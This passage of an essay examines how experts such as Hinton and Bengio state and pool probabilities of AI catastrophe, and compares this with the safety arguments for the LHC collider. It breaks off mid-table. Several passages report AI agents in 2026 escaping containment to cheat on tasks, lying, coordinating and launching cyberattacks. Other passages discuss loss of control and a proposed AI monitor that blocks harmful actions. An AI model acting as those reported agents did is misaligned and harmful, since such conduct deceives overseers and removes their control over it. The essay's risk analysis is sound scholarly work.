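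Including LeCun makes a very large difference. If Hinton is at 50% and Bengio at 20%, the two formulas give 35% and 33%, so it hardly matters which one a listener uses. If LeCun joins at 0.01%, the plain average is 23% and the log-odds average is 3%. (The three were not all answering the same question about the same period, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive the result is.)

LeCun's credentials are as good as the others'. The conciliatory view does not allow Hinton to exclude him for dismissing the danger. Hinton could fairly ask how well LeCun's past predictions about AI have turned out, or whether LeCun has answered the main arguments. But all three earned their reputations by getting neural networks to work. Such a record, like Alexander's against Pinker, is only weak evidence of good judgement about the danger.

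The answer also depends on whom Hinton means by "everybody I know". AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years at 14.4% on average, with a median of 5%. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk answered a similar question about the period before 2100, and their average was 34%, with a median of 25%. People who attend such a summit have usually thought about the subject for longer, but many of them took it up because they were already worried. The people Hinton knows could resemble either group, and he has not said which.

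### Counting the same opinion twice

Hinton's answer on *Newsnight* illustrates Kelly's point that agreement counts for less when people reach it less independently. He was reacting to Hubinger's figure, so a viewer who heard about both should not count them as two separate estimates of 10%. Hinton and Elon Musk have also each cited the other in support of what may be one guess. At a conference in March 2024, Musk said that he probably agreed with Hinton that the figure was about 10% or 20%. In the 2025 CBS interview, Hinton said that he happened to agree with Musk on 10 to 20%.

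Hinton's adjustment creates a further problem for anyone who wants to use his figure. If Person A in the example above follows his practice, she announces the plain average of 19% instead of her own 50%, while the other three announce their own views. A listener who averages the announcements gets (19 + 20 + 5 + 1)/4, or about 11%, instead of the 19% they would get by averaging the four original views. The result is too low because Person A has already allowed for the three lower opinions and the listener allows for them again. If Person A and the listener both average log-odds instead, the pooled figure falls from about 10% to about 6%.

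The listener's estimate can also be too high. If only Person D adjusts, the listener hears 50%, 20%, 5% and 19%, and arrives at 23.5%. If all four adjust fully, everyone announces 19% and the average is correct, but a listener would think the experts agree when their private views range from 1% to 50%. The listener would also be slow to notice if Person A found a serious flaw in the argument for danger and fell from 50% to 10%, because the announced figure would fall only to 9%, and nobody outside the group could tell whose mind had changed or why.

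One remedy is to ask people for their views before they adjust them for what others think. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed AI safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them to answer from their own understanding of the world as far as possible, without deferring to others. Nobody can do this completely. Hinton has talked with colleagues for decades, so his private view must already contain a good deal of theirs.

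### Whether to publish both figures

If Hinton gave both his private estimate and the one adjusted for other people's views each time, other experts could pool the private one and avoid counting the sceptics twice. The public would also learn that he came down from above 50% because other people disagree with him, not because he found a reason to think AI safer. A listener who thinks those people are badly informed may want to undo the adjustment.

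There are good reasons for giving only one number. Journalists would probably put "more than 50%" in the headline, though Hinton himself thinks that figure needs correcting. A speaker who gives two numbers can also point afterwards to whichever looks better. And most listeners want a number to act on, and the speaker's private estimate is the wrong one for that if the speaker believes other people's opinions are evidence.

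It isn't clear which figure Hinton believes. "I actually think" suggests that his credence is above 50% and that he announces a lower number out of politeness or caution. If so, he is misreporting his belief and giving the public a figure that nobody involved holds. But he also describes the lower figure as "plausible" once everyone's opinions are taken into account. This suggests that 10 to 20% is his considered credence, and that 50% is only where his own arguments would lead him before he considered other people's disagreement. That is a respectable position, and a conciliatory philosopher would recommend it.

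On balance, he should give both figures, starting with the adjusted one, and say plainly what each is. He could do this in a few seconds by saying, "I'd act on 10 to 20%. My own reasoning points higher, but people I respect think I'm wrong." The choice between the figures doesn't matter for a precaution that is worth taking whenever the risk is above 4%, but it might for a very costly one, such as halting AI development for many years.

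### The radiology forecast

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks Hinton should stop giving numbers. On Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026, he said that Hinton's 10% figure was "not grounded on science" and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (quoted by Scribner). He also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Huang has an obvious interest because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies depend on, but he could still be right about Hinton's record.

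Hinton replied in an interview with the *Guardian*, Constantin reports, that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison still depends on the 10% estimate, because people board buses every day knowing that there is some chance of a crash. It also works only if people lose little by not boarding, which Huang would deny.

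Hinton's best-known failed prediction dates from 2016. He said it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and that hospitals should stop training them. Lohr (2025) reported in the *New York Times* article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Mousa (2025) found in *Works in Progress* magazine that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. US regulators had approved several hundred AI products for radiologists by then, but radiologists used AI mostly as an aid.

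In June 2026 Hinton called his prediction about radiologists "a bad prediction" and explained why in an interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said he had overlooked that demand for scans is elastic, meaning that people want many more of them when they get cheaper. If AI lets a radiologist read twice as many scans and the number of scans triples, hospitals need 50% more radiologists. He had also misunderstood the job because he based his idea of it on a former student who did not much like people and spent all day interpreting scans. Most radiologists have other duties too, such as discussing treatment. He also said he was "way early", and he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, though he does not know whether there will then be more radiologists or fewer.

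This account is candid, but it keeps part of the forecast by dropping the deadline. No critic could ever show that "AI will read nearly all scans eventually" is false. Hinton also said he had thought of it as just a lecture at a hospital, not a public statement, but a widely shared video shows him making the remark at a conference in Toronto. The advice to stop training radiologists could have done harm if medical schools had followed it, because hospitals would have been short of staff as the number of scans grew.

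Hinton does seem to have learned something from his mistake. In the same interview he predicted that AI will replace everyone in call centres, but this time he first asked whether demand was elastic and decided that it was not. The interviewer objected that some companies now let their staff spend longer with each customer because AI handles the simple requests. If so, Hinton may be making the same mistake again. When he forecast mass unemployment in August, he at least added that ten years out "we have no idea what's going to happen" (Fore, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*).

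Elastic demand for scans has no bearing on whether a superintelligent system would obey people, but Hinton's more general mistake about radiology is relevant to forecasts of extinction. He reasoned from what a machine could do to what would happen in society, and paid too little attention to how people and institutions would respond. Extinction also depends on whether companies hand over control, whether governments step in, and whether engineers find and fix the faults in time. Doctors and hospitals adapted in ways he had not imagined, which is some reason to think he underestimates how people would respond to dangerous AI. It is a weaker reason if AI improves itself faster than anyone can respond, which is the case that worries him most.

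The timing error is harder to interpret because Hinton, who expected AI to take over hospital work too soon, also underestimated how quickly AI itself would improve. In the March 2023 interview, he said that until quite recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, and that he had cut this to 20 years or less. His record therefore gives no simple reason to expect catastrophe later than he does. It suggests that he is worse at predicting how quickly organisations adopt a technology than whether researchers can build it, although he was also too cautious about what researchers could build.

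Huang's claim that every prediction has been wrong is false, since Hinton backed neural networks for decades while most of his field doubted them. Hinton cites his own successes, telling the *Guardian* that people had dismissed rogue AI agents that talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". But neither man has counted how many of Hinton's predictions were right and how many were wrong, and a few chosen examples can make almost any forecaster look good or bad.

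The clearest lesson of Hinton's 2016 radiology forecast is that he was too confident. He called it obvious, but it depended on facts about medicine that he didn't know and that many radiologists could have told him. That failure gives him good reason to give weight to people who disagree with him and to lower his private estimate, which is above 50%. The forecast therefore counts more heavily against that estimate, which he rarely mentions, than against the 10 to 20% that Huang attacked.

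## Yoshua Bengio on cautious claims and cautious action

Hinton adjusts his estimate to account for other people's opinions. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, worries that researchers make errors because they want some conclusions to be true, and averaging opinions may not correct such errors. He described this problem in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), an essay he wrote soon after changing his own mind. The BBC had run a headline saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He replied that he had never said so, only that it is emotionally hard for someone who has built a career on doing good to consider that the work may do harm.

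### How a career can bias a judgement

Bengio began his research in 1986 and for most of his career gave little thought to its dangers. In 2019 he read *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but carried on as before. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, so he expected society to benefit from AI long before it became dangerous. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two its command of language had changed his mind, and he cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

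Bengio attributes the delay to people's desire to think well of themselves. A researcher who accepts that the work could be greatly destructive loses a source of pride, so reassuring arguments seem better than they are. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. In April 2026 Bengio told Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that money had nothing to do with the delay. He had known the arguments for more than a decade when fear for his children finally moved him. He thinks most people can't overcome a misleading emotion by reason alone and need a second emotion to counter it.

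An admission like this is more credible than an accusation against a rival. But people are often wrong about why they once believed something, and a simpler explanation is that AI was weak in 2019. Many people with no career in it also thought human-level systems were far off. Hinton made much the same mistake about timing. An emotion strong enough to overcome one bias can also create another. Love for a grandchild is a good reason to examine the arguments, but it isn't evidence about which are right.

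Wiblin objected that either side can attribute the other's beliefs to motives. Critics tell people like him that they have read too much science fiction, or that they need to believe their safety work matters. He finds this untrue and frustrating, and he doubts that AI developers are any more persuaded when someone explains away their beliefs. Bengio agreed that one has to answer the arguments one by one. He said he had hoped somebody would reassure him, but the people he talked to who thought all would be well hadn't convinced him. Wiblin's objection is sound. A motive is higher-order evidence, so it bears on how carefully a researcher should check an argument, but it can't show that the argument fails. In Christensen's example, only the volunteer may have taken the pill that ruins people's algebra, whereas here motives may have impaired the reasoning of both sides.

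### Averaging over views instead of people

In his essay, Bengio criticises both statements that doom is certain and statements that the risk is mere science fiction. He includes himself among those who have taken strong positions. Wiblin reminded him that in 2019 he had called such fears "ridiculous" in the *New York Times*, and Bengio answered that he had probably meant the scenario in the *Terminator* films.

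Admitting that one may be wrong, he writes, corresponds to the Bayesian approach of combining all views that are consistent with facts and logic, including those one rejects. Someone who follows this approach does not pick the likeliest account of the world and reason from that alone. They give each account a weight, which is the probability that it is correct, multiply the weight by the chance of catastrophe if it is correct, and add up the results. Here is an example with invented numbers:

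| View | Weight | Chance of catastrophe if the view is right | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will remain an easily controlled tool | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05 points |
| Control is hard, but engineers will probably manage it | 40% | 10% | 4 points |
| Superhuman AI escapes control unless someone finds a new method | 10% | 80% | 8 points |
| All three | 100% | | about 12% |

The weights change with the evidence. Suppose some AI agents break out of their test environments, and the chance of this was 10%, 30% and 60% under the three views. Multiplying each weight by that view's forecast and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives new weights of about 22%, 52% and 26%. The chance of catastrophe then rises to 26%. If no agent had broken out, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 8%.

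This differs from the pooling that Hinton seems to do, because it assigns weights to views, not people. An argument gains no weight when a hundred researchers repeat it, and a view that leads to bad forecasts loses weight however eminent its supporters are.

Bengio treats certainty and ridicule as the same fault. Someone who is certain gives one view a weight of 100% and the others zero. Evidence changes a weight by multiplying it, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so no evidence could bring the other views back. Bengio compares this to a familiar problem in machine learning, where several models can fit the same data equally well and still disagree strongly about cases unlike the data. A person who keeps only one of those models will not notice how little the data settle.

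The method leaves its hardest part, choosing and weighting the views, to judgement. In the table, two-thirds of the total comes from a view with a weight of only 10%, and halving that weight brings the total down to about 8%. People also disagree about which views pass the test of facts and logic. LeCun would probably exclude the third row, and some pessimists would exclude the first. High confidence isn't always a sign of a closed mind, either. If every credible view implied a 95% chance of disaster, the average would be 95% too. Bengio's criticism therefore applies to people who are certain without having ruled out the alternatives, and identifying them requires examining their arguments.

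### Szilard and Fermi

The central distinction in the essay comes from Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, who observed that being cautious means different things in science and in decision-making. A cautious scientist does not claim more than the evidence supports. A cautious decision-maker takes precautions before the evidence is complete. (Jeffrey divided the work in a similar way in the dispute over inductive risk.)

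Bengio's example is a disagreement between two physicists in 1939. Researchers had just discovered that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and someone might build a bomb. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. Leo Szilard later recalled that Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down this possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take every necessary precaution. Szilard also recalled that their colleague Isidor Rabi told Fermi that 10% was not a remote possibility if it meant they might die of it.

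In this account, Fermi and Szilard disagreed less about the probability than about how to act on it. Fermi had good reason not to announce that a chain reaction was coming, but that didn't justify leaving the possibility out of anyone's plans. Szilard's rule of assuming that the harm will happen goes too far in the other direction. With the figures used earlier, where a precaution prevents a loss of 50 units half the time, a 10% risk justifies spending up to 2.5 units, while Szilard's rule would justify spending up to 25. A 10% chance was still enough to justify keeping physicists' results from Germany, as Szilard wanted, because that was a small sacrifice by comparison.

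Szilard looks wise in this example because the chain reaction turned out to be possible. Other dangers given a 10% chance never materialized, after people had taken burdensome precautions. Szilard's largest precaution was the letter to President Roosevelt that he drafted and Albert Einstein signed, which helped to start the American bomb project. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and the United States dropped two on Japan. AI companies now make a similar argument, that they must build dangerous systems before less careful rivals do. Bengio rejects that argument in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an article for the news site Transformer. To be consistent, he must also ask which action the 10% chance justified when he cites Szilard as a model for acting on it.

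### Both roles before one audience

Szilard and Fermi each showed one kind of caution, and Bengio tries to combine the two. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), posted on September 11, he writes mostly as a scientist. He offers hypotheses about why, during the summer, AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and launched coordinated cyberattacks. He warns readers that words like "seek" and "try" are shorthand for a mechanism and imply nothing about consciousness. He concludes that such behaviour could become more severe unless developers change how they train their models.

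Twelve days later he told the UN Security Council, "The dangers are real and imminent," and in the next sentence he called the future "uncertain and debated" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He then asked for licences, compulsory liability insurance, and proof of safety before a company trains or releases a powerful system.

The summer's incidents support the word "real", but "imminent" is a forecast. In January Bengio told the World Economic Forum's *Radio Davos* podcast that he was "really agnostic" about whether AI with really dangerous capabilities was years away or a decade or two. The incidents are a fair reason to expect it sooner, but he did not tell the Council that he had changed his estimate, or by how much.

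At another UN event that month, he said that if AI keeps improving and nobody solves alignment, it is "almost certain" that some AI will get through people's defences (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). The two conditions keep this from being a prediction of disaster, though the coverage of Hubinger's post shows how easily readers overlook such conditions. The claim is still bold, because some researchers expect monitoring to catch a misbehaving AI in time.

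His statements about tolerable risk are harder to reconcile. In January he said that a 10% gamble with democracy or humanity was unacceptable, and that people should try to bring it down to one in a million. In April he told Wiblin that even 1% was too much. In October he endorsed the line that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". A limit of zero is useless as a guide, since every policy, even a complete halt to AI development, leaves some risk. Regulators could at least try to apply a limit of one in a million.

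One person can hold both roles, and Bengio sometimes does it well. He told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he did not know whether things would turn out badly, but that people should guard against the bad outcome because nobody has shown that the good one will prevail. He told Wiblin that the two of them might be wrong and that he hoped they were. In both cases, a listener can tell what he believes and what he wants done. At the Security Council, he made many demands but gave only half a sentence to his doubt. People who hear urgent demands tend to infer that the speaker is sure of the danger, so a speaker who isn't sure has to state the doubt as plainly as the demands.

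### A remedy of his own

*AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported in October that Bengio feared the race between companies could bring extinction closer. In January 2026, he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year (*AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, 2026). He had felt "desperate" three years earlier but was now "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals.

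Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop his proposal, Scientist AI. Developers now train models to imitate people and then to please them, and Bengio thinks this training gives the models unwanted goals. A Scientist AI would learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true, and would have no other objective. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he proposed using it to monitor other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that another AI's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit set by people. By April 2026 he believed that the same mathematics could also be used to build a safe AI that acts in the world.

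This mathematics is the main reason for his new confidence. He told Wiblin that he had spent about eight months working out conditions under which the AI is extremely unlikely to do harm of its own accord. A proof is a better reason for confidence than hope because other people can check it, but he had not yet published his. A proof also covers only systems that meet its conditions, and Bengio accepts that it offers no protection against people who misuse AI or remove its safeguards.

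Goldman notes that few researchers who focus on catastrophic risk share his optimism. Wiblin doubted that a Scientist AI would be more capable than today's models, because if it were, companies would be investing in it. Bengio replied that companies don't yet understand the idea and that competition keeps them making small changes to what they have. One listener commented that a system that only gives advice would lose to one that acts, just as a device that tells a soldier where to aim would lose to a robot that shoots. Another expected a Scientist AI to kill everyone too, but thought it was a better starting point. Other critics fear that a Scientist AI will come too late.

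Bengio can be optimistic about the method and still be alarmed about the world. Suppose a good outcome requires a sound method, enough time to build it, and companies or governments that will use it. If the chances of these are 50%, 40% and 30%, each assuming the ones before, the overall chance is 6%. If the mathematics makes a sound method 90% likely, the overall chance is still only about 11%. He said something similar in Davos, where he doubted there would be enough time and worried most about the politics.

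He may still have acquired a new bias. He told Goldman that people in AI companies avoid thoughts that threaten their idea of who they are, as he once did. But he has again built his work around something he believes will do good, and he has more to lose than before if it fails. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. In his October article, he wrote that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI under human control. He also urged employees to leave the leading companies and said that efforts like his lacked "people like you".

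Bengio has still kept warning about AI. Besides the speech and the October article, he joined Hinton and 400 other scientists in calling for an international regulator, as Nichols reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). These warnings are good evidence that he has not returned to the complacency he describes in his younger self. They are much weaker evidence that he judges his own remedy fairly, because LawZero can attract money and staff only if people believe that the danger is grave and that its method could work. If he has a bias, it is more likely to make him overrate Scientist AI and underrate other people's methods than to make him underrate the danger.

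One of his risk estimates already depends on this judgement. He told Wiblin that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI is probably more likely than loss of control, because he now sees a way to avoid loss of control. If he is too confident in Scientist AI, he may have ranked the two risks wrongly. He could make that mistake less likely by saying in advance which experimental results would lower his confidence.

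### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which keeps the two roles separate. Governments asked for a shared account of the evidence after a 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), summarises research on AI's capabilities and risks but recommends no policies.

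More than 30 people wrote the International AI Safety Report. They received comments on the draft from AI companies, civil society groups and a panel with members nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The writers had the final say. The United States declined to back this edition. Hinton and Narayanan were among the senior advisers and Kapoor was one of the writers, so people who disagree about extinction forecasts worked on the same text. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including the chair.

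The International AI Safety Report leaves open the disagreement over loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It reports that some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will prevent loss of control. It traces the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. This is more useful than a pooled probability because readers can see what evidence could change an expert's mind.

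When they have numerical estimates that differ, they sometimes print them side by side. In one study, two groups estimated the chance that AI progress speeds up so much that developments like those of 2018 to 2024 take only two years. The median estimate was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Reporting only the average of 14% would have hidden this disagreement.

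But "some experts" could mean a twentieth of the field or half of it. For progress up to 2030, Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios, ranging from a standstill to AI that matches or surpasses people at intellectual work, and call all of them plausible. The UN's climate panel attaches numbers to the terms on its likelihood scale, but Bengio and colleagues don't attach one to "plausible", so the word is little help to an official who needs to know whether a risk is above 4%.

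The process seems to restrain Bengio as chair. He is "very confident" about his favourite idea, AI that predicts without pursuing goals, but it gets only two sentences, which don't convey his confidence. They present it as one research direction among several, alongside efforts to inspect the inner workings of models and to use some AI systems to oversee others.

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects comes slowly. Governments that act early may lock in useless or harmful measures, and those that wait may leave people unprotected. Acting early risks a false alarm and waiting risks a miss, and Bengio and colleagues do not say how to weigh the two. Bengio also co-chairs a 40-member UN scientific panel on AI, whose first report goes a little further. According to Brookings, an American research institute,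 the panel argues that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

A report that so many people review is also slow to produce. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and found that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control. People regained control of the agents that escaped their containment in 2026, so this was not loss of control in the report's sense, but the escape made the finding less reassuring. Governments that wanted a newer assessment in September had Bengio's own speeches, which no panel had reviewed.

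## Particle collider safety and the chance that the argument is wrong

In 2008 a group of physicists had to convince the public that a catastrophe would not happen, the opposite of Hinton and Bengio's task. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring in which protons collide at almost the speed of light. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) describes the two main fears. The collisions might create tiny black holes that would consume the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert it into a dense lump of strange matter. Opponents asked the European Court of Human Rights to block the launch, and the court refused, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*.

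### The cosmic-ray argument and its gap

The main safety argument is that natural collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's have not destroyed the Earth. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for 4.5 billion years, and some carry far more energy than the LHC can produce. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, written for CERN by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), estimates that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have struck the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors would see about 10¹⁷ collisions over its lifetime. So the Earth has been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun, which is much bigger, through about a billion.

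Cosmic-ray collisions differ from LHC collisions in how fast their products move. A cosmic ray hits an atom that is almost at rest, so anything it creates moves very fast. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on and their momentum mostly cancels, so a black hole might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. This difference doesn't matter if the black hole has an electric charge, because electrical forces would stop even a fast one inside the Earth or the Sun. But a fast neutral black hole would pass through both, so their survival is little evidence that slow neutral ones are safe.

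Physicists expect any tiny black hole to evaporate immediately by emitting Hawking radiation, and *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that CERN's 2003 safety report relied on this. Hardly any physicists doubt it, but no experiment had detected the radiation by then. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if the theory were wrong and the LHC made stable, electrically neutral black holes.

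The LHC can make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at very short distances. Giddings and Mangano found that if this stronger gravity reaches no further than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the black hole consumed the Earth. If it reaches further, a black hole might consume the Earth much sooner, but it would also destroy white dwarfs. A white dwarf is a burnt-out star that packs about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. It is dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole, which would then consume the star about 19,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth. Giddings and Mangano list eight white dwarfs that are at least about 100 million years old and have magnetic fields too weak to keep cosmic rays away. If dangerous black holes could exist, cosmic rays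 would have created them on these stars and the stars would be gone.

The white dwarf test works whenever the stronger gravity reaches beyond about 1.5 nanometres, so the two halves of the argument overlap. Denser neutron stars provide a further check. Their magnetic fields deflect most cosmic rays, but many neutron stars orbit a companion star, and neutral black holes created on the companion would pass through the field without being deflected. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

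### A formula for fallible arguments

They did not publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. Nobody can be that sure they haven't made a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to allow for the chance that they have.

Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. If the disaster happens, it happens either when the argument is sound or when it is not, so

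P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, we get

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose that it is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. Then

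P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a new report that lowered the estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make no practical difference.

A second argument that does not share the first one's flaws would lower the chance that the safety case is wrong. Giddings and Mangano supply several. If the theory of evaporation is wrong, the closely related theory of how black holes lose their charge is probably wrong too. Black holes produced by cosmic rays would then stay charged and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and neither has been harmed so far. The calculations about dense stars matter only if that reasoning also fails.

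Ord and colleagues still thought the case for the LHC was incomplete. If people would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, then with 6.5 billion people on Earth at the time, the second term would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good basis for assuming that.

They also apply the formula to their own reasoning. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

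### How often arguments fail

An argument of this kind can fail because the theory is wrong, the model leaves out something important, or someone miscalculates. The physicist Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory that left out the heat produced by radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered.

To estimate how common serious flaws are, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Journals in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite studies of hospitals, where 1–2% of drug doses are wrong even though lives depend on them.

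This evidence comes from fields far from particle physics. Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be less prone to error, and that some retractions are for misconduct. A paper can also have a serious flaw and still reach the right conclusion. Physicists check a claim that the Earth is safe more carefully than a typical medical paper is checked, though the difference is hard to quantify. *Advancing Certainty*, a post on a forum about rationality, argues more generally that people who worry about overconfidence tend to overcorrect.

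A 1999 analysis of an earlier collider, Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, put the risk of a strangelet disaster below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw. People can observe only a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. (The white dwarf argument largely escapes this problem, since people would still be here to notice if white dwarfs were missing.) When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw, they got an even lower limit on the risk, one in a trillion per year. The case supports Ord and colleagues' point that experts easily overlook flaws, but it also shows that a flawed safety argument doesn't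 necessarily mean the collider is dangerous.

### Two nuclear calculations

During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere by fusing nitrogen nuclei in the air. Rudner later wondered how sure they had needed to be. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite before the first test in July 1945, but Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said in 1991 that they had already known it was impossible, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

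Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller later wrote the best-known version of the calculation, which IFPAN, a Polish physics institute, dates to April 1946. They found that hot air would lose more energy as radiation than fusion in it would release. They were uneasy about how narrow the margin became at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than those planned could produce such temperatures, and even then they expected a further loss of energy to stop the reaction. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Hundreds of nuclear explosions in the atmosphere have not ignited it, as the calculation predicted.

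The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, badly underestimated its yield. Their best guess was 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, but the bomb produced 15. They had assumed that only lithium-6, about 40% of the lithium in the fuel, would add much to the explosion, but the lithium-7 reacted too. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, as Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* recounts, and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

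The designers understood the nuclear theory, but their model left out a reaction. Their range of 4 to 8 megatons covered uncertainty within the model but not the chance that the model was wrong.

The ignition calculation was easier to get right because it only had to show that losses exceeded gains. A moderate error would not have changed the answer, whereas the Bravo designers needed an accurate figure. Giddings and Mangano also left room for error by making the worst plausible assumption wherever they were unsure. This protects well against a wrong number, but not against a process that nobody has included, like the reaction of lithium-7. We cannot infer how often such calculations fail from two famous cases, one right and one wrong.

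### What if the safety argument is flawed?

The chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is harder to estimate than the chance that it is flawed. A Physics World column called the appeal to "unknown unknowns" at the LHC a fallacy. It compared worried critics to a Chicken Little who announced that the sky was falling because an acorn could have hit her.

Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), reasoned similarly when a woman demanded that the government act against the LHC until somebody disproved her warning. The judges agreed that science must practically rule out a disaster on an apocalyptic scale. But they held that general distrust of the laws of physics does not amount to a warning. A person who wants the state to act has to explain coherently how the harm could happen, because otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a disaster.

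Ord and colleagues partly agree. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to. The LHC is different because physicists had described how a disaster might happen. Still, even if Giddings and Mangano made a mistake about white dwarfs, a disaster would also require extra dimensions of a suitable size and black holes that lose their charge but do not evaporate. These are good reasons to put the chance of disaster given a flaw well below one in a thousand. If that chance is one in a million, the total risk in the example falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. The LHC's safe operation since then does not show which figure is right, because we would almost certainly have been unharmed at a risk of one in a million too.

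### Applying the formula to a warning

Suppose an argument about AI, if sound, implies a 20% chance of catastrophe. A researcher thinks it is as likely to be flawed as sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it is flawed. The formula gives

P(X) = 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 10.5%

The formula can also be written as

P(X) = P(X|not A) + P(A) × [P(X|A) − P(X|not A)]

In this form, the researcher starts from the risk they would estimate without the argument, here 1%, and moves towards its conclusion in proportion to their confidence in the argument. Doubting an argument therefore raises the estimate when the argument implies a very small risk and lowers it when the argument implies a large one.

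| | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance it is sound | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
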